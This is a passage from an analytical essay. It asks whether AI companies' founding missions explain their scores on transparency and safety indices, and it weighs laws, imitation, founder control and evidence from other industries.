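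It is better to compare companies that SB 53 covers with companies that it probably does not. Between the two editions, the five American companies' scores fell by an average of 0.08 points. The scores of Z.ai and DeepSeek, which are probably below the law's revenue threshold, fell by an average of 0.40. One would expect this if the law were preventing larger declines, but the evidence is thin because DeepSeek's scores have swung by more than this for no obvious reason.

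Voluntary signatures are even harder to interpret. Companies that signed at least part of the EU code of practice scored 11 points higher on the Transparency Index than those that did not, but the more open companies were more willing to sign. The code came out halfway through the scoring, and Wan and colleagues doubt that it had affected anyone's disclosures by then.

Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which allows a useful comparison with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu notes that the compliance framework's promise to justify material changes within thirty days follows California's wording almost exactly. Promises that appear only in the Responsible Scaling Policy are closer to voluntary. But Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions of the compliance framework, so outsiders cannot check how its promises have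 changed.

The AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the EU has been able to fine companies since August 2026. In 2025 OpenAI scored 8% on explaining how it acquired its data, and Mistral scored zero. If both scores now rise sharply, the cause will be the law rather than either company's mission.

### Changes that a founding mission cannot explain

A company's founding mission is fixed, so it cannot by itself explain changes in the company's conduct. The Transparency Index has scored four of the nine companies three times, with very different results.

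| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

In 2023 Meta scored highest of the four companies and Anthropic lowest. By 2025 Anthropic scored higher than Meta, although neither company's founding purpose had changed. The three safety-branded companies averaged 41 in both years, so the gap in their favour appeared because Meta's score fell. Part of that fall comes from the harder questions in the 2025 edition. Meta had also earned many of its early points by disclosing how it built its models, and it disclosed less about this in 2025.

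xAI's drop in the Safety Index raises the same problem for the wide grouping. Musk's claim to offer a safer alternative dates from 2023 and cannot have caused a fall in 2026. SpaceX bought the company between the two editions, and xAI stopped answering the survey. Either of these is a better candidate.

OpenAI's record suggests that the wording of a mission matters little. It removed safety from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024, yet its Safety Index score was higher in July 2026 than a year earlier. Its Transparency Index score fell over roughly the same period, so the evidence is mixed, but neither score closely tracks the change in wording.

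A founding mission could still shape how a company behaves at first, before commercial pressure, new owners and new laws change that behavior. To study this, an analyst would have to track things that change, such as who runs the company or how many people work on safety. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 will be a good test because its mission stayed the same while its owners and its obligations to them changed.

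### Imitation and the "race to the top"

All the comparisons so far leave out any effect that one company's mission has on its competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company sets a visible safety standard and competitors match it to avoid looking worse to customers, recruits and regulators.

If this works, the gap between Anthropic and its competitors understates what its mission has achieved. Suppose the mission raises Anthropic's own score by 1.5 points and imitation raises Meta's by 0.5. The scorecards would show a gap of one point, although the mission had improved both companies. The gap would shrink as the strategy worked better, and if every company copied Anthropic perfectly, an analyst would conclude that its mission made no difference.

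The order of events fits Anthropic's claim. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's, and nine more companies followed.

But the companies may have been responding to the same outside pressure. METR, then called ARC Evals, was already promoting policies of this kind in 2023, and the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park that November. In October, OpenAI had announced a team to prepare for catastrophic risks. Most of the later frameworks followed a promise that developers made to governments in Seoul. Regulators can also influence what the frameworks contain. Wan and colleagues point out that the harmful manipulation risk Google DeepMind added to its framework matched one that the EU code had named.

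Eight of the companies that signed in Seoul never published a framework, so the race has not reached all of them. The fall in xAI's score is also hard to reconcile with the theory, since Anthropic's score barely changed over the same period.

Companies can also copy a retreat. One of the Institute's reviewers wrote that "Anthropic's retreat on its safety framework has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates only partly support this. OpenAI added its exception for competitors' behaviour ten months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, though it may have copied the escape clause already in Anthropic's policy. Meta loosened its rule two months after Anthropic's retreat. No public evidence shows that either company acted because of Anthropic.

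Comparing developers with each other would not reveal a decline they all shared. If Anthropic and every other developer lowered their standards by half a point, the gap between them would stay the same, but the public would be worse off.

Similar disclosures are only weak evidence of copying. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same mark on 85 of the Transparency Index's 100 indicators, and OpenAI disclosed only two things that Anthropic did not. Their shared origin could explain that as easily as imitation. Google matches Amazon on 82 indicators and Anthropic on 77, which suggests that being a giant cloud company shapes Google's disclosures at least as much as its laboratory's mission does. Companies also match on indicators that neither discloses. xAI and Midjourney match on 88, mostly because both disclose almost nothing.

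### Who joins, who leaves and who holds power

A mission statement cannot test a model or delay a release. If a mission affects conduct, it has to do so through people.

A company that advertises a safety mission may attract researchers who care about safety, and they may then press for more tests and fuller system cards. Anthropic's first staff came largely from OpenAI, and Jan Leike joined it after leaving OpenAI in protest. But this kind of recruitment can widen the gap between companies without making the industry safer. Leike's move would raise Anthropic's score and perhaps lower OpenAI's, with the same number of people working on safety overall. The mission makes the industry safer only if it draws in people who would otherwise have worked on something else, or if the people it attracts achieve more at Anthropic than they would have elsewhere.

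Departures can work in the other direction. A company that breaks with its stated purpose may lose the employees who believed in it, which is one of the few penalties for doing so. OpenAI has lost several safety leaders this way, yet it remains second in the Safety Index, so the penalty has not been decisive. A more useful measure would be whether the work these people led continued after they left.

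The clearest evidence concerns founders' power over their companies. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg appear to be as worried about AI as the founders of Anthropic, but they do not control Google's lobbying, and Google has opposed safety bills much as Meta has. Amodei and his co-founders control Anthropic, which has supported several such bills and refused the Pentagon's terms. Musk controls xAI but has not made it as careful as his warnings imply it should be. Founders therefore seem to need control for their concern about safety to affect a company's conduct, but control is not enough.

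### Evidence from other industries

There are too few frontier AI companies for a strong test, so industries with more companies are worth examining. Results there depend on whether a mission changes how an organisation works or only what it announces.

Nursing homes offer one of the closest parallels, because non-profit and for-profit homes provide the same service. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies. In 40 of them, every statistically significant difference favoured the non-profit homes, and in three, every one favoured the for-profit homes. The non-profit homes had more or better-qualified staff and fewer patients with pressure ulcers. But they also had a different legal form and no shareholders to pay, which is not true of any of the three AI developers today.

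Companies that state a purpose without changing their structure do worse. In 2019 the chief executives of 181 large American companies signed a declaration that companies should serve customers, workers and communities as well as shareholders. Raghunandan and Rajgopal, in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, found that the signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often than other companies in the same industries. Regulators watch large companies more closely, which may explain some of the difference.

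*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) found that the values large American companies proclaimed on their websites had no relation to the companies' performance. Companies whose employees thought managers were honest and ethical did perform better. Publicly traded companies found it harder to keep that reputation among their staff, which is a reason to watch Anthropic after its listing. The study measured commercial performance, so it bears on safety only indirectly.

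Founders' early choices seem to last. Baron and Hannan (2002), in *Organizational Blueprints for Success in High-Tech Start-Ups*, followed nearly 200 young Silicon Valley companies and found that the founders' first ideas about how to choose, manage and keep staff shaped the companies for years. Companies that later changed these arrangements lost more employees. The departures from OpenAI after it moved towards products would fit that pattern, although the study covered employment, not safety.

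The chemical industry's experience is discouraging for schemes such as the Frontier Model Forum. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care, whose members promised to improve their environmental record. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members improved more slowly than non-members, and argued that a scheme with no penalties attracts companies that want the reputation without doing the work. The AI companies' pledges at the White House and in Seoul had no penalties either.

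### What the data can rule out

The table shows whether each explanation could account for the whole gap on its own. One that could not may still account for part of it.

| Explanation | Most useful comparison | Can the data rule it out as the whole cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Size and exposure | Big companies without a mission trail the three by 11 points on the White House commitments, against 33 for all signatories without one | Probably, but it may account for most of the gap there |
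| Capability | xAI reports similar abilities to its competitors and tests far less | Yes for xAI; not for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai |
| Open weights | Open developers disclose more on average | Yes for disclosure; less clearly for grades that reward monitoring |
| Business customers | Companies with both kinds of customer still differ by 18 points | Yes among the nine, though it may separate Anthropic from OpenAI |
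| Country | The gap among American companies is 1.33 points, against 1.56 for all nine | Yes |
| Legal duty | The three published frameworks before any law required them | Yes up to 2025; not for changes since |
| Founding mission alone | Scores at xAI, OpenAI and Meta changed while their founding missions did not | Yes for changes over time; no for differences in level |
| Imitation | Competitors followed Anthropic's policy within months, but under other pressures too | No, and it could hide or exaggerate the mission's effect |
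| Founders and staff who care about safety and have the power to act | Anthropic and Google differ on legislation although their AI leaders voice similar concerns | No; it fits the evidence best but rests on very few companies |
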